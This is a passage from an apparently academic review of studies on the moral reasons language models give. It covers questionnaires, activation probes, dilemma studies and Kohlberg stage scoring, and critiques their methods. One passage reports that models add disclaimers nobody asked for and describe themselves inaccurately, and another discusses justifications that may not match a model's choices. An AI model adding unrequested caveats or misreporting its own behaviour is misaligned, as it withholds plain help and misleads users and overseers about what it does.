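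*Entropy* measures how varied the mix is. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which must add up to 1, it is the sum of −p × log₂ p. It is zero if a speaker uses only one register and highest when all are equally common, which for six registers gives 2.58 bits. The Finnish mix has an entropy of about 1.8 bits, the same as if people used three and a half registers equally often. A fall in entropy after training would mean that the model's reasons had become less varied. Entropy does not depend on which register has which share, so a model that swapped its civic and market shares would have the same entropy.

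The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares two mixes directly. The researcher averages the two sets of shares, takes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average of the two separate entropies. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no register in common. Suppose a model's reasons are 40% civic, 40% industrial and 20% market before training, and 60%, 30% and 10% after it. The divergence is only about 0.03, although most people would call a 20-point rise in civic reasons large. The divergence also doesn't show which registers gained or lost share, so it is of little use without the shares next to it. Because two samples from an unchanged model will differ a little by chance, the researcher also needs a baseline, which can come from running the same model twice.

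### Nobody has tried the orders of worth on model answers

No published study appears to have sorted a language model's answers by the orders of worth. Solans and colleagues classified text written by people, and the hand-coded studies used newspapers and online journalism. The closest study is *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), in which four models divided social budgets for Spain and Germany and justified their choices. GPT-4o used the word "billion" about four hundred times for each country, typically to say that a given amount "ensures" something. Claude and DeepSeek wrote more about "support", "programs", "care" and "integration".

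Word counts can show that the models write differently, but they don't establish which kinds of reasons the models give, so they aren't enough to call the first style market and the second civic. The task was about budgets, so amounts of money were bound to come up, and a claim that ten billion ensures decent pensions uses the pensions to justify the money. "Programs" could belong to industrial planning as easily as to civic solidarity, and "care" has no exact place in the scheme.

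Studies of language models therefore classify reasons using other schemes, and only some of their evidence carries over. If a model gives more fairness reasons after training, that is reasonable evidence that it has moved towards the civic register. But a study that uses only moral foundations can't detect a move towards or away from efficiency, fame or price.

The missing study looks feasible. A researcher could write questions about public decisions where several registers apply, so that civic, industrial and market reasons would be common enough to count and correct. Fame and domestic reasons would be harder, since they appeared in only 3% and 2% of the Finnish claims. If they are as rare in chatbots' answers, people would have to read thousands of answers to find out whether training had made them rarer.

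## What moral questionnaires and internal probes show

Counting reasons in free text is slow, so a questionnaire that the model answers with numbers looks like a shortcut. Another is to examine the calculations inside the model instead of its answers. Researchers have used both methods to study care, fairness, loyalty and the other moral foundations in models. Neither method records the reasons a model gives for a decision, so the results are relevant here only if ratings or internal activity predict those reasons.

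### Giving a model a test written for people

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items. Respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgements of right and wrong, or how much they agree with a statement such as "It can never be right to kill a human being". A scoring key turns the ratings into one score for each of five foundations.

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave these items to Google's PaLM and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each prompt contained the instructions, the allowed ratings from 0 to 5 and an example rating, which they varied to avoid steering the result. They asked each question 50 times, each time in a fresh prompt, and kept the most common answer. They compared the models' scores with those of 1,613 anonymous internet users, 7,226 American students and 478 South Korean students,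 grouped by politics.

They measured the distance between a model and a group by adding up the differences between their five scores. DaVinci2, a large version of GPT-3, was closest to the conservative internet users (1.23) and much further from the liberal ones (4.03). Most of the other models were also closest to a conservative group. The exception was DaVinci3, which they believed OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They reported that it was further from people than DaVinci2, and suggested that this kind of training moves a model away from human opinion. But in their figures, DaVinci3 was further than DaVinci2 from three of the nine groups, closer to five and equally far from one, so the conclusion depends on which groups are compared.

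Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether the model's moral foundation scores were linked to its behaviour. They found prompts that raised DaVinci2's score on each foundation, then asked the model to donate to a children's charity. It offered $145 on average with the loyalty prompt ("You would sacrifice yourself for your country") and $88 with the care prompt ("You do not like to cause harm"). But a prompt can change the ratings and the donation separately, so this is weak evidence that a model's ratings predict its behaviour without such prompts.

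### Kirgis and the American baseline

Two years later, Kirgis (2025) found the opposite political pattern in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. The study replaced the abstract statements with 116 one-sentence vignettes, each describing a breach of one moral foundation or merely of a social norm. In a fairness vignette, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam. In a loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The model rates how wrong the behaviour is, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely").

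Kirgis lists 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some, Kirgis could read the probability of each rating and take a weighted average. A model that gives a probability of 70% to "3", 20% to "2" and 10% to "4" would score 2.9. For the rest, Kirgis averaged ten answers. The human baseline was the average rating from a nationally representative sample of Americans in a survey published in 2015.

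Models and people ranked the vignettes in roughly the same order. On average, though, the models rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the Americans did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially with OpenAI's models. Kirgis describes the pattern as a liberal slant because, in American surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more equally.

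The gap also grew with capability. For almost every developer, the larger and newer models were further from the human average than the smaller and older ones, with a shift towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. Kirgis found this by reducing all the ratings to their two main patterns and plotting the models and the human baseline on one map. The map leaves out any other patterns in the data, and Kirgis gives no figure for how closely distance follows capability. More capable models also tend to be newer and to have had more training after pretraining, so capability itself may not be the cause.

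Kirgis makes no causal claim. Models from the same developer cluster together, which fine-tuning and human feedback could explain, but so could differences in pretraining text. Kirgis also suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train for. In the vignette, for example, the employee is telling the truth about his company. If that explanation is right, the low loyalty ratings may be weak evidence of how a model treats the domestic register, where loyalty means standing by people one has long known.

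### Rankings instead of ratings

The layout of a rating scale affects the answers models give. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the moral foundations test and two tests of prejudice. Rewording the items made little difference, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers to a test of sexism. Scores also vary with the language of the test. In *One Model, Many Morals*, the same models scored unusually high on sanctity in Hindi and unusually low on loyalty in Russian. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) examines another weakness, item transparency, meaning that respondents can often tell what an item is meant to measure. A model that has learned to sound fair could rate fairness highly even if it doesn't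 act fairly elsewhere.

Forced choices also prevent a respondent from calling everything important, as a scale allows. For *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,079 dilemmas with help from GPT-4o. Each had six possible actions that matched the six foundations. Given all six actions, every model chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. But the preferences changed with the number of options. GPT-4o hardly ever picked the sanctity action from a list, but it agreed to that action fairly often when asked only whether to take it. GPT-4o was still the most consistent model in the study, possibly partly because it had helped write the dilemmas.

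Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models have a ranking at all. Any ranking must be *transitive*, which means that if harm is worse than betrayal, and betrayal is worse than disobedience, then harm must be worse than disobedience. They used seven principles: the six foundations, with care divided into physical and emotional care. Five models chose the morally worse vignette in each pair. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which makes 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in all. The researchers read the probability of each choice directly from the model.

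A set passed the weak test if a single ranking agreed with the model's more likely choice in every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets passed. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would pass about once in 416 sets (a probability of 7!/2²¹). The strict test required the model to choose the higher-ranked option with at least 90% probability in every pair. Only 8 sets passed it, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

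A model might also switch between several rankings. Suppose it judges harm worse than betrayal 60% of the time and betrayal worse than disobedience 60% of the time, but harm worse than disobedience only 40% of the time. A mixture of rankings can produce these numbers, although no single ranking can. Only 13 sets passed the test for such a mixture.

Swapping the order of the two situations disrupted the results most, changing the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok judged physical harm the worst of the seven breaches before the swap and the second least bad after it. If a model tended to pick the first situation and the same principle always came first, that habit could even create a ranking, and the swap would then reverse it.

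Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies do. Four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The averages passed partly because averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle, where the mixture test is easy to pass. With three principles, any probabilities between one third and two thirds pass automatically. Averaging could hide similar instability in Kirgis's results. All five models had to answer without reasoning first, though, and their answers might be more stable if they could reason. The vignettes about physical harm were also more severe than those about disloyalty at every level, so the shared ranking may partly reflect severity.

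Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used a much longer list of 140 moral statements. They asked 35 people from 22 countries to sort the statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number of places in each column. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and a program used each ranking to place the statements in the columns. Each model ranked them 20 times, half of those at a setting that allows more randomness, for a total of 240 sorts.

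The human sorts formed three outlooks, which the researchers named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). The models did not match them well. On two measures of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the best scores were 0.372 and 0.176. These scores are hard to interpret because they compare disagreement among 35 people with random variation between repeated runs of a single model, and there is no obvious reason why the two should be similar. Two Qwen models could not be scored because they gave practically the same ranking every time.

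In a simpler and more informative comparison from the same study, Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking with the human outlook it resembled most. The median correlation was only 0.14, and the maximum was 0.33. The rankings also depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-5.1's repeated rankings correlated with each other at 0.48 at the less random setting, but its average rankings before and after the researchers paraphrased the prompt correlated at only 0.10. A ranking that changes this much with the prompt is a poor guide to what the model will emphasise in an explanation.

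### Moral directions inside a model

Probing examines a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text, so it doesn't depend on a questionnaire's answer format. To find a direction for care, a researcher averages the activations for texts about harm, does the same for comparison texts, and subtracts one average from the other.

A toy model with two activations per text shows how this works. If the care texts average (3, 1) and the comparison texts average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so the care direction runs along the first activation. The researcher scales the direction to length 1 and scores a new text by how far its activations lie along it. A text with activations (2.5, 4) would score 2.5, whatever its second activation was. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the method is the same.

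Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. The models came in seven pairs, each with a *base* model, which had only been through pretraining, and an *instruct* version, which the developer had trained further as an assistant. The team built the directions from about 200 scenarios per foundation, then tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They checked whether posts about care, for example, scored higher on the care direction than comparison posts.

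All five foundations were separable in all seven base models, so pretraining on ordinary text is enough for a model to distinguish them to some degree. The separation was modest. At the best layer, scores for posts about a foundation and scores for comparison posts were 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, then even at the largest distance, a random post about sanctity would outscore a random comparison post only about 69% of the time. That is enough to detect a difference between groups of posts, but not to label single posts.

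Later training rearranged these directions differently in different models. The team measured the change in separation at the layer where the base model had done best. They also tested *steering* (adding a direction to the activations while the model runs) and measured how much it changed the model's ratings on a newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire.

| Model | Separation after further training | Effect of steering after further training |
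|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Care up by 0.35 | Up from 0.41 to 1.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Little change (at most 0.14) | Up |
| Mistral 7B | Sanctity up by 0.25 | Up from 0.13 to 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Down on all five, by 0.09 to 0.34 | Down to between a half and a quarter |
| Larger Qwen models | Mostly slightly down | Down to between a half and a quarter |

The increases in separation are more convincing than the decreases. The team picked the layer where the base model scored highest, which left the instruct version more room to fall than to rise, so some of the decline may come from that choice. The steering results do not depend on the choice of layer in the same way, and they also show Qwen models moving in the opposite direction from Llama and Mistral.

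Llama's directions also became more stable. In the 8B base model, posts about a foundation scored below the social-norm baseline in 33% of layers, compared with only 4% in the instruct version. The team then used *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into many simpler features, and found that care in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct divides into features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Across all 14 models, steering moved the questionnaire ratings smoothly in 68 of 70 cases.

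This is good evidence that the directions affect ratings. But Yu and colleagues did not analyse the models' explanations, so nobody knows whether a stronger care direction leads Llama to give more care-based reasons. The instruct models had also gone through every later stage of training, so comparing their first and last versions can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning.

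Independent work supports the claim about pretraining. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of six moral foundations on three small base models. The classifiers' directions were distinct but shared a common component. Their average similarity was 0.26, on a scale where unrelated directions score about 0, compared with 0.013 for six directions for non-moral concepts such as tense and grammaticality. In one of the models, the moral pattern appeared within the first 5,000 of 36,000 recorded training steps. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component may be emotional charge rather than morality.

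The non-moral classifiers all reached 100% accuracy, so a model's ability to tell two kinds of text apart is weak evidence. Researchers could probably find directions for efficiency, price and fame just as easily. None of these studies looked for them, and finding them would not show that the model uses them to justify anything.

### How much the civic probe can bear

Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) probe for something close to a register in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, where they argue that models lack an internal sense of people as members of a shared public life. They wrote two versions of 100 everyday scenarios, such as a child falling over in the park. One version began "Pretend you're a civic person" and the other replaced "civic" with a word such as "independent" or "professional". The difference in activations between the versions gave a direction for civic thinking. They then ran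 35 new scenarios without the instruction and measured where the model's activations fell on a scale from 0 for the alternative to 1 for civic.

On Llama 2, the score was 0.75 against "detached" but only 0.20 against "independent". It fell to −0.047 for "communal" against "independent". A similar probe for honesty scored 0.707. Mistral and Llama 3 also scored close to zero for "communal" against "independent". Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers have trained honesty into models but neglected civic structure.

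The method can't support such a strong conclusion. Several scores fall outside the intended range of 0 to 1, including one of 1.034. The scenarios used to find the direction included an instruction to play a role. The test scenarios did not, and some ended with a question, so a neutral prompt may score near "independent" partly because of its format. A direction found from one pair of words also worked for other pairs, but every pair included "civic", so a direction that merely detected that word would have passed the same check. The honesty probe used different texts, which makes its score a doubtful benchmark.

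Changing the words made little difference in the checks Ceresa and Ceresa ran, where "embedded" gave almost the same result as "communal". So the study suggests that, in three small and fairly old models, neutral scenarios produce activations closer to those for "independent" than to those for "civic". It does not show that these models avoid civic reasons. Ceresa and Ceresa acknowledge that they measured representation, not behaviour, and that a model could still produce civic-sounding text. They did not try steering, which could have shown whether the direction changes answers. Their idea of "civic" also concerns roles and obligations between people, and a scenario about helping a child in a park hardly tests whether a model would defend a public decision by appealing to equality.

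### Whether ratings predict reasons

A model may rate unfairness as extremely wrong but not mention fairness when it explains a decision. For example, if a council provides loan figures and asks which library to close, the model may talk about efficiency because nobody in the question has cheated. Testing the link would require collecting ratings and explanations from the same models and measuring how well one predicts the other. No study here reports such a measure for fairness.

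Kirgis came closest to measuring the reasons models give, by scoring the language of the one-sentence justifications that models could add to their ratings. For each moral foundation, the method compares every word with a line that runs from vice words such as "harm" to virtue words such as "care". Models from xAI used less language of care and fairness than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their ratings differed in roughly the same way. But Kirgis judged this match by eye and did not calculate a correlation. The vignettes also supplied much of the vocabulary, since a model that comments on a student copying answers will probably write about cheating whatever rating it gives.

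*One Model, Many Morals* also has both kinds of data, in six languages. It uses the questionnaire as a complementary diagnostic and bases its main conclusions on explanations and decisions, so it does not test whether one kind of data predicts the other.

Jung and colleagues asked 16 models for advice on everyday dilemmas and had GPT-4o score whether the advice favoured each moral foundation. The models' questionnaire scores had negative or only weak positive correlations with the advice. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so a modest link could still exist. The advice alone also doesn't reveal a model's reasons, since two models can give the same advice for different reasons.

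Models' self-descriptions may not match their behaviour even when the test isn't borrowed from psychology. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. When 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour, their ratings had an average correlation of just 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions, with verbosity a partial exception at 0.40. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions agreed better with model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18), which is another reason to check a model judge's labels against human ones. The items did not concern morality, so the result makes a gap between fairness ratings and fairness reasons more likely but does not prove it.

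Zheng and colleagues may already have most of the data for a direct test. After each sort, they asked for a short reason for each of the eight highest-ranked and eight lowest-ranked statements, which comes to 3,840 reasons from models and 560 from people. They used these only to help interpret the rankings. Coders could label each reason by kind and check whether a model that ranks a statement about equality near the top also defends it by appealing to equality, or says that equal societies are more productive.

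## Classic dilemmas with the model's reasons sorted

Dilemmas reveal more about a model's reasons than rating scales do, because the model has to choose between two bad options and explain its choice in writing. Researchers have often used famous cases such as the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They usually sort the model's reasons by moral theory or by Kohlberg's stages, so any evidence about registers is indirect.

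### Who the car should save

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons that 85 models gave in 640 versions of one dilemma. A self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups, and the model must choose which to save. Each group has one to five people, who vary in gender, age, fitness and social status (doctor, executive, criminal or homeless). The cases follow the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected over 40 million human judgements about such crashes.

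The team built their scheme, MoralLens, by reading about 100 answers and listing 16 common rationales. They classed eight as consequentialist and eight as deontological. The last column below adds the nearest register, which is often a loose match.

| Rationale | Class in MoralLens | Nearest register |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives; save those with the most years left; save the strong, who are likelier to survive | Consequentialist | Industrial, loosely |
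| Save those who will contribute most to society; save those who have contributed most | Consequentialist | Industrial, loosely |
| Save those with the most dependents | Consequentialist | Domestic, loosely |
| Save those who would inspire others most | Consequentialist | Fame or inspired |
| Save the weaker, so that everyone has a chance of surviving | Consequentialist | None |
| Treat everyone as equal; choose at random; follow the law | Deontological | Civic |
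| Save the vulnerable; save the underprivileged | Deontological | Civic, or care |
| Save the innocent before wrongdoers | Deontological | None |
| Favour humans over animals; respect animals' rights | Deontological | None |

A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read each explanation and listed its rationales in order of relevance. The first rationale has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The score is the consequentialist share of the total weight minus the deontological share, so it runs from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist). Suppose an answer's first rationale is the years a boy has left to live (consequentialist) and its second is the equal worth of all lives (deontological). The weights are 1 and 1/2, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3 and the score is about 0.33.

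The judge agreed with human labels fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that were right with the share of the human labels that it found. But the check was small. One graduate student in machine learning labelled 64 answers, and a second labelled eight. All the answers came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and in all of them the model had reasoned before deciding. The study's main result compares answers like these with answers that begin with a decision, and the judge's accuracy on the second kind is unknown.

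### Reasons before and after the decision

Samway and colleagues told models either to reason step by step and then decide, or to decide and then explain. The second order produces post-hoc explanations. These are the average scores, for all cases and for each kind of difference between the groups:

| Order | All cases | Age | Gender | Social status | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 0.052 | 0.364 | −0.143 | −0.042 | 0.028 |
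| Decision first | 0.230 | 0.576 | −0.003 | 0.103 | 0.243 |

Roughly 53% of the weighted rationales were consequentialist when models reasoned first, and 62% when they decided first. This difference is solid, because it has the same direction in all four kinds of case. Samway and colleagues summarise the results as models favouring deontological reasons before a decision and consequentialist ones after it. The first half of that summary is too strong, since the score when models reasoned first, 0.052, is still slightly consequentialist, and only the gender and status cases fall below zero.

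They suggest that a model that decides first relies on associations from its training, then justifies its choice by pointing to good consequences. This is a guess, but the most obvious alternative, that the reasons differ because the decisions differ, does not fit the results well. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Saving more people invites a consequentialist reason, so such reasons should have been more common when models reasoned first, but they were more common when models decided first.

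A difference in wording may have contributed, however. When the prompt asked for a decision followed by a "Scratchpad", most models wrote the scratchpad first anyway, so the team renamed that part "Reasoning", but only in the decision-first prompt. The new label might lead models to give different reasons even in the same position, because "Scratchpad" suggests rough working and "Reasoning" after a decision suggests a finished defence of it.

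### Equal groups, unequal groups and reasoning models

All the models gave more deontological reasons when the two groups were the same size than when one was larger. This is partly because "save the most lives" can't settle a choice between equal groups, such as five girls and five elderly women, so the model has to use another reason or call the choice arbitrary.

The contrast was larger in more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models with higher MMLU scores were more consequentialist about unequal groups and more deontological about equal ones. Over all cases the two trends nearly cancelled out, leaving a weak correlation (−0.23) that could easily be due to chance. A model with an overall score near zero may therefore change its reasons sharply depending on whether the groups are equal.

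The overall score therefore also depends on which cases the researchers wrote. With more cases about age, the same models would have looked more consequentialist, because those cases prompt them to cite how many years people have left to live.

Samway and colleagues also compared six *reasoning models*, which deliberate at length before they answer, with the most similar ordinary models. The reasoning model scored higher in five of the six pairs, and the average difference over all six was 0.16. The team suggests that the reinforcement learning used to produce reasoning models may have contributed. But two of the pairs each compare a single Qwen 3 model with its reasoning mode off and on, and the score was still higher with the mode on, rising from −0.23 to −0.01 in one pair and from −0.04 to 0.13 in the other. Extra training can't explain a difference between two modes of the same model,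 but the mode itself or the lower randomness setting used with it could. The texts also differ in purpose, since a reasoning model deliberates to work out its answer, while an ordinary model writes its explanation for the user. The team's comparison of four models before and after preference training is better evidence about the effects of training.

### Thirteen models and Kohlberg's stages

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) sorted reasons by Kohlberg's six stages instead. They gave 13 models six dilemmas. In the best known, Heinz must decide whether to save his dying wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. The others were the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered each dilemma three times under each of three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step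 reasoning, and one that asked the model to answer as a moral philosopher. A model judge then assigned each answer a stage.

| Stage | Kind of reason | Models' answers | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment and obedience | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest and exchange | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Approval and being a good person | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Social contract and rights | 55% | 15% |
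| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | 5% |

The two highest stages account for 86% of the models' answers and about 20% of people's. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two columns is about 0.36 bits. Many programs output its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is about 0.60.

Kasat and colleagues report a higher figure, an average of 0.71 over the 13 models. An average over models can exceed the figure for their pooled answers, because the pooled answers can cover a wider range than each model's own. In one of the paper's charts, Qwen3-32B gives only stage 5 answers and Qwen3-235B only stage 6 answers. By the same formula, they are 0.68 and 0.86 bits from the human column, or 0.77 on average. An equal mixture of their answers is only 0.63 bits away, because it covers two stages, which is slightly more like the human spread.

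High stages dominate whichever of the paper's figures are right, but some of the figures are inconsistent. Another chart shows stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11% each, which is too few to make up 10% of all answers. The average stage in the pooled table is 5.12, while the mean of the 13 models' own averages is 5.38. The model averages may come from a smaller set of 234 scores, one for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt.

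The human column is less reliable. Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine study as one source of their human baseline, but that study recorded whom people would save, not the stage of their reasons. The column's round numbers agree with the usual view that most adults reason at stage 4. However, a third of the models' answers came from the prompt to play a moral philosopher, an instruction the human sample did not receive. Those answers averaged 5.61, against 5.20 for the plain prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the plain prompt alone, the models would still score far above the human column.

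This result is the closest to a count of registers among those from classic dilemmas. Only 4% of answers were at stages 1 to 3, where domestic, fame and market reasons would mostly fall, so the models can't have relied much on family ties, approval or exchange. The table doesn't show how often they appealed to efficiency, which has no clear stage.

### Did alignment training supply the rhetoric?

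Kasat and colleagues call their explanation *moral ventriloquism*. They argue that alignment training, which makes a model behave as its developer intends, teaches it to talk like a mature moral thinker without the development that normally comes first. In their account, human raters reward answers about rights, dignity and avoiding harm, so the model gives such answers to any moral question. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it properly.

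Such a test needs models without alignment training, and the study has none. It divides its 13 models into general models trained with human feedback, coding models and reasoning models, all of which had further training after pretraining. The type of training had no significant effect on stage (p = 0.065). With so few models, a real effect could easily have gone undetected, so this result neither supports nor refutes the explanation. In one follow-up comparison, among the largest models, reasoning models scored significantly higher than general ones (p = 0.039).

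The significance tests are also too lenient because they treat the 234 scores as independent, although each model contributed 18 of them. If one model tends to talk about universal principles, that tendency is counted 18 times. The reported effect of model size (p = 0.003) has the same weakness.

Kasat and colleagues cite Qwen3-30B Coder in response to the objection that they can't separate the effect of training from other causes. They reason that a coding model receives less moral feedback in training, and they report that this one used fewer moral words and reached lower stages than its general-purpose counterparts. But in their own list of averages, the coder scored 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, the general model closest to it in size, scored only 5.00. The coder scored below two much larger Qwen models and above GPT-4o, which scored 5.22. Its smaller moral vocabulary is also weak evidence,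 because coding models wrote shorter answers (198 words on average, against 241 for general models), and shorter answers have less room for different words.

The scoring may also be biased. The judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3, all aligned models that may treat any mention of rights as a sign of stage 5. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the three judges agree, citing their similar average stages (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35). Judges with the same average can still disagree about many individual answers, and even real agreement would not rule out a shared bias. The paper also argues that uniform inflation can't explain why scores are so consistent across dilemmas. That may hold if a judge adds half a stage to every score, but a judge that puts every answer about rights at stage 5 or 6 would make different dilemmas look alike.

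The paper is more cautious in its discussion of limitations than in its headline. It accepts that the evidence is correlational, that Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble the goals of alignment training, and that future work should check the scores against human labels.

Pretraining could explain the high stages equally well. Heinz and the trolley appear in many textbooks and lecture notes, often alongside discussions of rights and universal principles. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) found that models readily recognised such dilemmas and named the relevant philosophical traditions, but they warn that models may just repeat a well-rehearsed summary of a famous case. When asked to place their own reasoning on Kohlberg's scale, the models put most of it at stages 5 and 6, and they spread human reasoning more widely across the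 scale. Neuman and colleagues don't treat this as moral development, because models don't go through childhood and a high stage may reflect only familiarity with the vocabulary.

That point also weakens the assumption behind *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that a model which really reasoned about morality would move up through the stages as it grew larger and end up near the typical adult. There is no obvious reason to expect this of a model that learned ethics from philosophers' writing, whether or not it reasons. A direct test would be to give the six dilemmas to a base model and to its aligned version, the kind of comparison Neuman and colleagues call for.

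### Do models ignore the dilemma?

Kasat and colleagues also claim that models give practically the same answer to every dilemma, citing intraclass correlations above 0.90. An *intraclass correlation* compares how much scores differ between subjects with how much they vary within each subject. In the version they describe, the models are the subjects and the dilemmas are the raters.

That version ignores any difference between dilemmas that affects all models equally. Suppose three models score 6.0, 5.5 and 5.0 on the trolley problem, and 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0 on stolen food. Every model drops a full stage from one dilemma to the other, yet the correlation is 1. A high value means only that the models keep their positions relative to each other, so it can't show that they ignore the dilemma. The design also produces one number for the whole group, yet the paper reports a separate number for each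 model. One chart uses a different version of the statistic and describes DeepSeek V3.1 as notably inconsistent, although the paper claims that every model exceeds 0.90.

The average stages are better evidence for the claim. They range only from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, so the stage hardly depends on the dilemma. But a stage is broad enough that different reasons, suited to different problems, could both count as stage 5, such as "the patient has a right to know" and "a life matters more than the chemist's property". The models' choices also depended on the dilemma. They nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly always kept it in the doctor's.

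Neuman and colleagues give a clearer example of reasons that change with the case. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, the only way to save the five people is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Seven of their eight models would divert the trolley, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro would also push, arguing that the numbers are the same. GPT-5 justified diverting the trolley by the reduction in total harm and refused to push because that would be direct, intentional killing. DeepSeek V3.1 also cited the numbers in the first case and a prohibition on killing in the second. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case. Philosophers have discussed this pair of cases for decades, so the models may have memorized the contrast.

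### When the reason and the choice seem not to match

Kasat and colleagues report that some models give a high-stage reason for a choice that suits a lower stage, a mismatch they call *moral decoupling*. Overall, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated (Cramér's V = 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1). The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

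In Kohlberg's scheme, reasons have stages but choices don't. Someone can refuse to steal the drug for fear of prison, which is stage 1, or because a society can't function if people ignore each other's property rights, which might be stage 5. Kasat and colleagues appear to give choices a stage by treating breaking a rule as the principled option. A model that tells a patient the truth because patients have a right to decide about their own treatment would then look inconsistent, although its reason supports its choice. A real mismatch would matter a great deal, because it would mean that a model's justification doesn't fit its own decision.

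A more informative test would be to have coders read each answer and judge whether the stated reason supports the chosen option. This would find real contradictions without assuming that rule-breakers are more principled, but it would not measure faithfulness.

### Reasoning within a given framework

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use other kinds of moral reasons when asked, which neither of the studies above did. It used 150 scenarios that supplement a larger set of 1,000. Experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning within one of five ethical frameworks, and the prompt specified which framework to use. A model judge checked 14 models' reasoning and final answers against the criteria. A score of 100 means a text met every criterion and contained none of the listed mistakes.

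| Framework | Central question | Score for reasoning | Score for final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Could everyone follow this rule? | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | Which act produces the most well-being? | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | Which principles could nobody reasonably reject? | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | What would a person of good character do? | 58.0 | 73.5 |
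| Gauthierian contractarianism | What would self-interested people agree to for mutual benefit? | 56.7 | 68.8 |

Chiu and colleagues describe the high scores for Kant and Bentham as partiality. They suggest that it comes from either the amount of academic writing on these frameworks or training on human preferences, but they tested neither explanation. "Partiality" is also misleading, because the models had no choice of framework. The scores measure how skillfully the models used each framework, and a model may be skilled with a framework it would not choose on its own. A study of preference would have to let the models choose.

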